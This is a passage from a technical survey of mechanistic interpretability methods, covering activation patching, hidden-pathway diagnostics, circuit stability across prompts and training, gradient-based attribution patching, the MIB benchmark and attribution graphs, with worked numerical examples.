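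These percentages depend on how easy the pathways are to use. Liu and Chen calibrated them so that going one natural standard deviation past the threshold moves the logit difference by about 3, close to GPT-2 small's average margin on the Mary-and-John task. The experiment therefore shows that DAS will use a convenient shortcut if one exists, but not how often models contain them.

The researchers also tried a *restricted* search that excluded the ordinary DAS direction and the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most. The search should fail if those directions contain the real signal. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples with out-of-range pathways, and 76% to 100% of those successes relied mainly on the pathways.

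Grant and colleagues' loss acts on the patched state itself. A different penalty, on unnatural activity in the later layers, helped ordinary DAS in GPT-2 small. On the gender task with out-of-range pathways, it cut the share of successful patches that relied on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't solve the problem for the restricted search, where fewer patches succeeded but at least 92% of those that did still relied on the planted pathways.

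### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the unmodified models and counted the successful patches with a value above 1. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task. The restricted search produced no successful patches above 1 in GPT-2 small or the Pythia models. When it excluded only the ordinary DAS direction and the single direction of greatest variation, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, and none of the 2,232 successes had a value above 1. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that models spread real signals over many directions, so a search can still find part of the signal when it excludes the most obvious directions.

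In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 restricted successes on the is/are task exceeded the threshold when the search excluded one direction of greatest variation, and 47 of 155 did when it excluded four. On the gender task, the numbers were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. On the Mary-and-John task, there were none. All the cases above the threshold came from patches to the last token at layer 20, and they involved neurons that are normally active but went beyond their usual range. Their patched states were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural ones than those of full patches at the same site.

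Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because the diagnosis can't be confirmed in an unmodified model, which has no pathway to switch off. Clamping may also set off self-repair, which would make HPC a poor estimate of how much the answer depended on unusual activity. The restricted search succeeded on only about 6% of is/are examples, so the 30% applies to a small group of patches found by a search designed to avoid the obvious signal.

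The low figures for ordinary patches are reassuring only about wrong mechanisms that push neurons out of their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention or another position.

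### Checking the range in practice

Few studies measure how unusual their patched states are. One exception is *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which examines what happens when a model has to say how confident it is in an answer. The researchers suspected that Gemma 3 27B evaluates its answer before it is asked about confidence and stores the result at the line break just after the answer.

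To test this, they replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the layer 25 residual stream at the line break recovered 24.3% of the original confidence. Restoring it at the next token instead recovered effectively none (−1.4%).

They then compared each patched state with the state it replaced, using the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths. For comparison, they calculated the same measures for pairs of states from 3,000 ordinary trials. At the line break, 90% of these pairs had a cosine between 0.998 and 1.000 and a length ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. The patch changed the state by a normal amount, with a cosine of 0.999. It changed the state just as much at the next token, where patching had no effect. If the patch had worked by disturbing the model in a general way, it should have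 had an effect at both positions.

Kumaran and colleagues say that all their interventions stayed within the natural range, but their table contains exceptions. They also pushed activations towards high or low confidence by adding a vector. At the stronger of their two main settings, the cosine fell to between 0.992 and 0.995, below the 5th percentile for natural pairs. Small differences in cosine matter near 1, where 0.998 is an angle of about 3.6 degrees and 0.992 is about 7.3. The weaker setting stayed within the range and also changed the model's stated confidence, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger one.

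This check rules out a large, general disturbance at the patched site but not a hidden pathway, because Liu and Chen's interventions often looked ordinary there even when they succeeded through the wrong mechanism. A swap experiment gives better evidence. Kumaran and colleagues copied the whole state at the line break from one trial to another, so the inserted vector was always one the model had produced naturally. Inserting states from low-confidence trials lowered confidence in high-confidence trials, and the reverse swap raised confidence in low-confidence ones. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between trials with similar confidence, which also mix two prompts but should leave the confidence signal roughly unchanged.

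## When the mechanism changes between prompts, training and generated tokens

The third part of the fixed-regime assumption, a shared mechanism, can fail even when each patch is sound. The mechanism may differ between prompts, stages of training, and generated tokens.

### Moderated mediation

Statisticians speak of *moderated mediation* when a third variable, the moderator, changes the size or sign of an indirect effect. Suppose a model answers questions such as "Is it true that Paris is in France?" and "Is it false that Paris is in France?", and one head carries the information that the claim about Paris is correct. The corrupted prompts replace "Paris" with "Rome", and the output measure is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Denoising the head raises this measure by 1 on the "true" questions and lowers it by 1 on the "false" ones. Over equal numbers of both, the average indirect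 effect is

$$\tfrac12(+1) + \tfrac12(-1) = 0,$$

so a researcher who looked only at the average would leave out a head that affects every answer. If a share $p$ of the questions contains "true", the average is $2p - 1$. It is 0.5 for a dataset with 75% "true" questions and −0.5 for one with 25%.

A moderator $w$ can change what the head writes or how later layers use it. If the prompt changes the head's output by $\beta(w)$, and each unit of that output changes the logit difference by $\theta(w)$, the indirect effect is $\beta(w)\,\theta(w)$. In the example, $\theta$ changes sign because later layers use the same signal in opposite ways. The indirect effect would also change sign if the head wrote opposite signals and later layers used them in the same way. Inserting the same vector into both kinds of prompt would distinguish the two cases.

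A change of sign doesn't prove that the model has two separate circuits. If we measure the right answer minus the wrong one, the head's effect is +1 on both kinds of question, since "no" is the right answer to the second kind. The interaction INT is also a form of moderation, with the rest of the same prompt as the moderator, so it depends on which corrupted prompt we choose ("When a component's effect depends on the rest of the network").

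### Different circuits for the same task

An obvious check is to run circuit discovery separately on different groups of prompts and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences found this way reflect different mechanisms. Each prompt in their main task consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the correct continuation is the sixth word. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from all four bands together. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, with new words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

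The circuits did look specialised. In the four larger models, rarer words gave larger circuits, and in every model circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. Overlap is usually measured by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, a small but statistically reliable gap.

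Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the extra edges by adding those found for only one condition to the edges common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition where ACDC had found the added edges and by 0.733 on the others. Edges that seem specific to rare words therefore help almost as much with common words. Only about 1% of these edges appeared in all three repeats. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

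Even the three circuits for a single band shared only 21% to 27% of their edges in the largest model, yet each did about equally well on the others' data. ACDC seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of edges, much as it keeps one input of an OR gate and discards the other. A small difference in the prompts can then change which edges it keeps, even if the model does the task the same way.

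In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones, which fits this account less well. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a second task, on subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not systematically larger, and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

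The same tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuits also differed in both structure and function. The result for word frequency is still limited because the circuits combine all token positions and treat each component as a unit, so they would not show a difference between positions or between features inside one head.

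Other differences between prompts may change the mechanism more than word frequency does. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and others traced the Mary-and-John task prompt by prompt and found families of circuits that follow the sentence template. The same name-mover head could carry different signals under different templates while keeping its general role. Franco and others did not test whether a circuit from one family also works for the others, so their results don't establish how many mechanisms there are.

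### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Circuit discovery usually averages each edge's score over a dataset before deciding which edges to keep. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact indirect effect of every edge in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean.

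That amount of variation has more than one possible explanation. If an edge has the same effect on 80% of prompts and none on the other 20%, the standard deviation is half the mean, since $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}/0.8 = 0.5$. But an edge that is active on every prompt and varies in strength can give the same ratio. To tell whether the mechanism changes or only the size of its effect, researchers would have to look at the distribution of the scores and at what distinguishes the prompts with low ones.

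Méloux and colleagues also measured how the variation affects the final circuit. They used a faster, gradient-based method to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models on three standard tasks. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement, keeping its size the same, and repeated the search on each sample. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Circuits were more alike when the datasets were freshly generated (0.790) or the prompts were paraphrased (0.799), perhaps partly because sampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and duplicates others.

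The copying experiments show that low overlap can be harmless, but here it probably did some harm. The circuits from the redrawn datasets gave a different answer from the full model 44% of the time on average. The search method may explain some of these differences. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method in their four larger models, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

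The researcher's settings add further variation. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, under one combination of settings, the circuit for the task about years had a Jaccard index of just 0.086 with the typical circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* finds that small changes in ablation method can greatly change a circuit's score, because the ablation helps determine what task the circuit has to perform. For example, if a head outside the circuit receives its average output over sentences from the same template, that average already supplies the sentence structure. With an average over unrelated text, the circuit has to compute the structure itself.

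Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much circuits overlap when the dataset is redrawn, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This overlap figure is useful, but the copying experiments suggest also testing whether each circuit performs the task on the other groups' prompts.

### Different training, different maps

The clearest cases of different mechanisms come from comparing networks that had different training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* studies a two-layer transformer that predicts the next state of a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. Every training sequence comes from one of $K$ chains over the same ten states. The network can either estimate the probabilities from the sequence in front of it or recognise which of the $K$ chains it is seeing and recall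 that chain's probabilities. It can do both using single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four phases:

| Phase | How the network predicts | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single states | how often each state has occurred | first attention layer averages over the sequence; first MLP layer converts the average to logits |
| Generalising, pairs | what followed the current state before | first attention layer reads the previous state; second finds earlier matches and copies what came next |
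| Memorising, single states | recognises the chain from its state frequencies | first attention layer averages over the sequence; both MLP layers combine the result with the current state |
| Memorising, pairs | recognises the chain from its transitions | second attention layer averages over all pairs; second MLP layer looks up the probabilities |

The researchers traced these circuits by replacing the value passed along each edge with its average, one edge at a time, and measuring the change in the prediction. They also patched the second attention layer in the last of the four phases. When they copied its output from a sequence produced by chain B into one produced by chain A, the network predicted with B's probabilities. The layer therefore carries the identity of the chain in this phase, whereas in the generalising phase based on pairs it carries an estimate of the probabilities. A causal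 map showing only that the layer matters would not show this difference.

A network's phase depends on $K$ and on how long it has trained. All the networks start by using state frequencies. With few chains they then memorise, and with many they switch abruptly to generalising from pairs. In between, a network can generalise for a while and later memorise, so a map made at one checkpoint may be wrong for the next. Near the boundary, at about 94 chains, the outcome depends on the random starting point. Of 64 networks trained on the same kind of data, some soon began to generalise from pairs and others had not done so after 50,000 steps. In mediation terms, the moderators here are the amount of training and the variety of the data, rather than the prompt.

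Causal maps also differ between models that learn to answer directly and models that learn to write out intermediate steps first (a *chain of thought*). In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers both ways on artificial facts and used causal tracing to see which states the answer depends on. Tasks included naming the entity with the highest value of some attribute, such as the tallest of three people, and sorting entities by value. The important states were concentrated in layers 1 to 7 in the models that answered directly, but no clear pattern linked particular tokens to the answer in the models that wrote out the values first.

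Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the written steps make the computation more distributed. But we would also expect a map without peaks if the answer needs several of the written values together, as with an AND gate. Chains of thought don't always produce such a map. On a third task, which follows a chain of relations such as person to company to city, the model that wrote out its steps showed a clear sequence of important states in the middle and upper layers. The direct model failed this task completely on new entities, so there was no successful direct mechanism to compare with.

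The role of the written steps also changed during training. On the comparison and sorting tasks, the models at first often gave right answers after wrong or contradictory steps, and the answers and steps agreed only later. A researcher who traced the answer during the earlier period might find that it barely depended on the steps, but that result wouldn't describe the finished model.

Mechanisms may also differ between model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares language models of about a billion parameters from different training pipelines. It concludes that they achieve the same abilities through different mechanisms, so no single circuit underlies an ability across families.

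### A patch that changes the next token

The effects discussed so far mostly concern a single prediction. To write a longer answer, a model runs again for each token, and each generated token is added to the next input. A patch at one step can therefore affect later steps in two ways. Attention can carry the altered activations to later positions, and the patch can change which token is generated, so that the rest of the answer continues from different text.

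The second route can greatly amplify a small effect. Suppose the top token leads the runner-up by 0.1 logits and a patch changes this difference to −0.1. The probabilities hardly move, but a model that always picks the top token now picks the other one, and every later step runs on a different input. Researchers can block this route by feeding the model the original tokens while the patch is in place, which is called *teacher forcing*. This measures the patch's effect with the text held fixed, like Pearl's controlled direct effects. If the model samples its tokens, the answer can change even without a patch, so the experiment needs unpatched samples for comparison.

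Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used the randomness of sampling to compare runs of the same prompt. He sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that 27 prompts produced both right and wrong answers. For example, the model continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with the correct answer, Naypyidaw, and sometimes with Yangon. The internal states are identical until the model samples its first token, so the runs differ only because of that choice and what follows from it.

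For eight of these prompts, Akarlar replaced the residual stream at the first generated token, in one layer, with its value from a run with the opposite outcome, then let the model continue writing. Inserting a state from a wrong run into a right one led to a wrong answer in 68.5% of trials on average across all 28 layers, with a peak of 87.5% at layer 20. The reverse patch led to a right answer in 16.0% on average, with a peak of 33.3% at layer 24. He interprets wrong answers as an *attractor*, a state that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

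The controls only partly support this conclusion. For the correcting patch, sampling the prompt again without a patch gave a right answer 10.4% of the time, and patches from a different prompt or from another wrong run each gave one 12.5% of the time. The corrupting patch had no matching control, such as inserting a state from another right run. This matters because nearly 90% of samples from the chosen prompts were not correct even without a patch.

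The rates are also unstable, with only 24 trials for each. The paper gives the correcting patch's rate at layer 20 on the first generated token as 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% in different places. Sustaining the patch over four tokens raised the rate from 12.5% to 33.3%, an increase no larger than the spread among those four figures. At the same layer, the corrupting patch had a rate of 58.3% in another part of the study, well below the 87.5% peak. Corruption still looks easier than correction, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

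The gap could have explanations other than an attractor. If a right answer requires several states to be right, one wrong state can spoil it but one right state can't repair it, again as in an AND gate. The text also matters, because a patch meant to correct "Yangon" leaves that word in the input, where later steps can read it again. Akarlar acknowledges that the first differing token changes the input to later steps, so the experiment measures the consequences of the split rather than its cause.

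Written reasoning makes the problem harder because the text can hold intermediate results. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct add numbers of up to six digits. Adding 47 and 38, for example, requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. Linear probes could decode such carries from the model's activations about equally well early and late in its final training.

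Dalton then tried to transfer a carry from one problem to another. He paired problems that differed in the carry into one column, so that a successful transfer would change only that digit of the answer. He replaced the layer 27 activations of the eight tokens before that column's calculation. In 64 test pairs, the patch never produced the predicted answer. Distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap, succeeded in 1.6% of cases in the earlier version of the model and 12.5% in the later one.

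These results don't show that the model works without carries. Dalton notes that the carry may be spread out or stored in a nonlinear form, or that the patches may have been in the wrong place. The model may not use carries as the school method does. The patch may also have changed an internal carry, which the model then recomputed from the digits in the text.

Dalton held the model's written solution fixed by teacher forcing and blocked attention to one part of it at a time. In the later versions of the model, blocking the parts about carries changed subsequent predictions more than blocking random parts did. All three versions also answered more accurately when given a solution written by the final version than when given one written by either earlier version. The final version's advantage therefore lies at least partly in the text it writes, which patching a few activations does not change.

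### The population behind an average

According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching supports a claim about the average effect of an intervention on the tested prompts. It doesn't establish that the effect will be the same on new prompts, or that the patched component is the only mechanism, since other routes may work equally well. They examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers often use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

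*Certified Interventional Fidelity* proposes writing every such claim as an explicit average,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of prompts, $\Pi$ is the population of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the logit difference that a patch recovers. The method gives a range for $\theta$ that stays valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing.

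Changing $\Pi$ can reverse the conclusion. One experiment tested whether a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits matched the original when the researcher replaced some activations in both with activations from another image. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each figure measures the simplified network's fidelity only under that replacement probability.

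On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, restoring three name movers recovered 96.4% of the logit difference on average, and restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2%. These are denoising results, so they don't conflict with the finding that corrupting a name mover in the clean run does little damage. Scores below 0 are counted as 0 and scores above 1 as 1, so a patch with a recovery of 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half would have a reported average of 0.5. A narrow range around an average therefore doesn't show that one mechanism operates on every prompt. The paper states that it addresses estimation, not whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

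A properly limited claim specifies the model, the prompts, the intervention and the measure, for example: "In GPT-2 small, inserting the clean output of head 9.9 into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575 on average across 1,000 Mary-and-John prompts paired with prompts containing three unrelated names." If researchers suspect a moderator, such as the sentence template, they should also report the effect separately for each group. For generated text, they need to say whether the later tokens were fixed or free to change.

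## Methods that hold part of the computation fixed

Some methods impose a fixed regime instead of testing for one. Path patching does this when it freezes the heads between a sender and a receiver. *Attribution patching* and *attribution graphs* go further. Attribution patching treats the rest of the network as linear, which reduces the compute enough to score every component at once. Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns and normalisation scales, so that the computation on one prompt splits into contributions that add up. The results are exact for the simplified network, but they apply to the real model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

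### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Exact patching needs a forward pass for every component it tests. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes record every activation $n$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. The backward pass computes the gradient of the output measure $Y$, which is how fast $Y$ changes as each activation changes. The estimated effect of noising is

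$$\hat I(n) = (n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} .$$

This is a change in $Y$, so it estimates the NIE with its sign reversed. If we take the gradient in the corrupted run instead and reverse the difference, we estimate the PIE. Both estimates are exact if the rest of the network is affine.

A gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect can be wrong when the patch switches a ReLU on or off. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and a patch moves $x$ from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimated change is 0, but the output rises from 0 to 1. If the patch instead moves $x$ from 2 to 0, the gradient at 2 is 1, so the estimated drop is 2, but the output falls by only 1.

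Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect and then patch the top ones exactly. This reveals which of those effects were overestimated, but it misses any component whose estimate is wrongly near zero. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this method found the most important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components. The method was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text. They also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts, so a head with opposite effects on two kinds of question still gets a high score.

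### Saturation, cancellation and integrated gradients

Attention is a common source of missed components. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is an S-shaped function of its score, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the patch moves the score from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, but the gradient at the starting point gives an estimated fall of only 0.03. The improved method, AtP\*, therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly for queries and keys, and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

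Estimates can also go wrong when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer's gradient is equivalent to freezing its output at the clean value, so at least some of the passes separate the opposing effects. In one experiment, two of the three worst misses that this step corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which points to heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

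Kramár and colleagues check for components that AtP\* still misses by patching random subsets of the low-ranked components and calculating an upper limit on the largest effect among them. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable where interactions are large.

*Integrated gradients* account for curvature by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. In the ReLU example, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1. With only five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the estimate is 1.2.

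The version most used for finding circuits scores edges. If a sender outputs $a$ in the clean run and $a'$ in the corrupted run, and $h$ is the receiver's input, the edge's score is

$$(a - a') \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h}\bigg|_{e' + \frac{k}{Z}(e - e')} ,$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the two prompts' embeddings and $Z$ is usually 5. This method, *EAP-IG-inputs*, runs the model on mixtures of the two prompts. A vector partway between the embeddings of "Mary" and "John" stands for no token, so the method gets a better estimate by visiting states that no natural prompt produces. A slower variant, EAP-IG-activations, mixes the activations of one layer at a time.

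Using integrated gradients instead of plain gradients matters more for how a circuit performs than for which edges it contains. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared both estimates with exact patching on subject–verb agreement. At about 250 edges, the plain-gradient circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the integrated-gradient one did, but it reproduced the model's behaviour much less well, probably because it lacked a single edge from the input to the first MLP layer. In the Mary-and-John task, the smallest plain-gradient circuit that included 90% of the nodes found by hand had a faithfulness of 0%.

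### How large a patch can be

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, measured how well linear estimates hold as an intervention grows. They added a vector $\epsilon J$ to the residual stream of GPT-2 models, varied the amplitude $\epsilon$, and compared the change in logit difference with the change that the gradient predicts. They also tested whether two vectors have additive effects, using the error

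$$\frac{\big|\,\delta y[J_1 + J_2] - \delta y[J_1] - \delta y[J_2]\,\big|}{|\delta y[J_1]| + |\delta y[J_2]|} ,$$

where $\delta y$ is the change in output. The numerator is the size of an interaction, with two directions at one site in place of a mediator and its bypass.

For a prompt ending in "The capital of Spain is", with both vectors added after layer 7 at the last token, the two kinds of error stayed mostly below 20% over the tested range. At some other sites the response stayed close to the prediction, but at others it bent strongly away, so no single amplitude limit applies to the whole network. Large interventions were also harder to trace through the layers. When the researchers recorded a disturbance at an intermediate layer and reinserted it there in a fresh run, the later layers reproduced the original response well at moderate amplitudes but less well at large ones.

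A second test is closer to ordinary patching. For 20 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", they took the difference between the two residual vectors at the last token and added it to the first run at several amplitudes, where 1 is a full patch. The gradient predicted the shift towards "Paris" with a small median relative error throughout the tested range, although the absolute error grew with amplitude. But they ran this test after layer 10 of GPT-2 small, where only one of the twelve layers remains, so it gives little evidence about patches made with most of the network still to run.

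### Ranking the methods on a benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them on the same ones: the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the edges of a model, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking and replaces everything outside them with activations from a changed prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

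$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge replaced. Two scores summarise a method over all circuit sizes, with $k$ as the share of edges in the circuit:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that favour the right answer strongly. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is 0 if the circuits match the full model at every size. These are the scores of some methods on the Mary-and-John task:

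| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average over all tasks and models. It beat exact patching in Qwen by a wide margin, even though it only approximates what exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for exact patching, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that exact patching tests one edge at a time, while the benchmark removes many edges together.

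CMD is the more relevant score for finding out how the untouched model works, because a high CPR is not evidence that a circuit resembles the model. A CPR of 2 means that the circuits' logit difference, measured from the fully patched baseline, averages twice the full model's. This can happen if a method leaves out the components that oppose the right answer. The learned mask, trained to preserve the model's behaviour, has a CPR close to 1 and a low CMD.

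Later methods have improved both scores, though unevenly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams, tested on hidden data. Combining three gradient-based rankings with a learned mask raised CPR on the Mary-and-John task to 2.43 in GPT-2 small. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the prompts, and obtained some of the lowest CMD scores. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, however, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the plain gradient.

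Another method deliberately estimates something other than a single patch. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, start from a form of self-repair inside attention. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both changes it to 0. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ the gradient with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the score $a_j$ is

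$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k) .$$

The gradient with respect to an attention score is zero when all the attended positions contribute equally. With two such positions, the gradient correctly predicts that a single patch removing one score has no effect, but a circuit needs at least one of the two positions.

Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways. It flattens the softmax so that positions with different values enter the sum, treats normalisation scales as constants, and halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. If $x$ rises from 0 to 3, the product $4x \cdot 5x$ rises by 180, but multiplying the gradient at $x = 3$ by the change in $x$ gives 360, because this counts the effect of $x$ once through each factor. On the benchmark's public data, GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13, compared with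 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. Its CMD was only comparable to that of EAP-IG-inputs, so the gain may lie mainly in telling helpful edges from harmful ones. Edin and colleagues also note that a joint estimate suits only interventions that would change all the interacting scores together. GIM assumes that they would.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching gives each component or edge a score but doesn't say what information it carries. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that breaks the computation on one prompt into many small, labelled steps. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a companion paper by Lindsey and others examines in detail. The procedure is:

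1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network that imitates the MLP layers using millions of *features*. Only a few are active on any token, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and normalisation scales.
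3. Replace the MLP layers with the features, and hold the recorded patterns and scales fixed.
4. At each layer and position, add an *error term* equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation.
5. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, token embedding and error term on every later feature and on the output, then remove the parts with little influence.

With attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold. The total input to a feature $t$ is therefore a plain sum,

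$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature (or 1 for an embedding or error term) and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$. Longer routes pass through other features, and the graph shows each step separately.

The method needs no corrupted prompt, and it gives exact direct effects within the simplified network. One backward pass from a feature gives the direct effects of everything before it on that feature. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released an open-source version, *circuit-tracer*, that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

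For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows one group of pathways computing the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. The pathways meet at features for 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The other pathways were mostly intact.

The effects of a feature's inputs on the output don't necessarily add up, even though the inputs themselves do. Suppose a feature needs a total input above 5 to become active, and two earlier features supply 3 each. In the graph, each is assigned half of the 6. But removing either one leaves 3, which is below the threshold, so the feature turns off completely. The feature acts as an AND gate, which can't be identified from the edge weights alone.

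### What the frozen parts hide

A graph with frozen attention shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku connects "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but leaves out the important step of finding the earlier position that followed "Aunt". Likewise, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention, so a graph with frozen attention would show "Mary" reaching the output but miss most of what selected that name.

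The methods count different parts of a patch's effect. Suppose a patch raises a head's attention weight on some position from 0.5 to 0.8, and the value there from 2 to 3. The head's output rises from 1 to 2.4.

| Part of the change | Amount |
|---|---|
| New value with the old weight, $0.5 \times 1$ | 0.5 |
| New weight with the old value, $0.3 \times 2$ | 0.6 |
| Both changes together, $0.3 \times 1$ | 0.3 |

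Frozen attention keeps only the 0.5. Attribution patching also includes the 0.6, if the gradient predicts the new weight correctly, but misses the 0.3.

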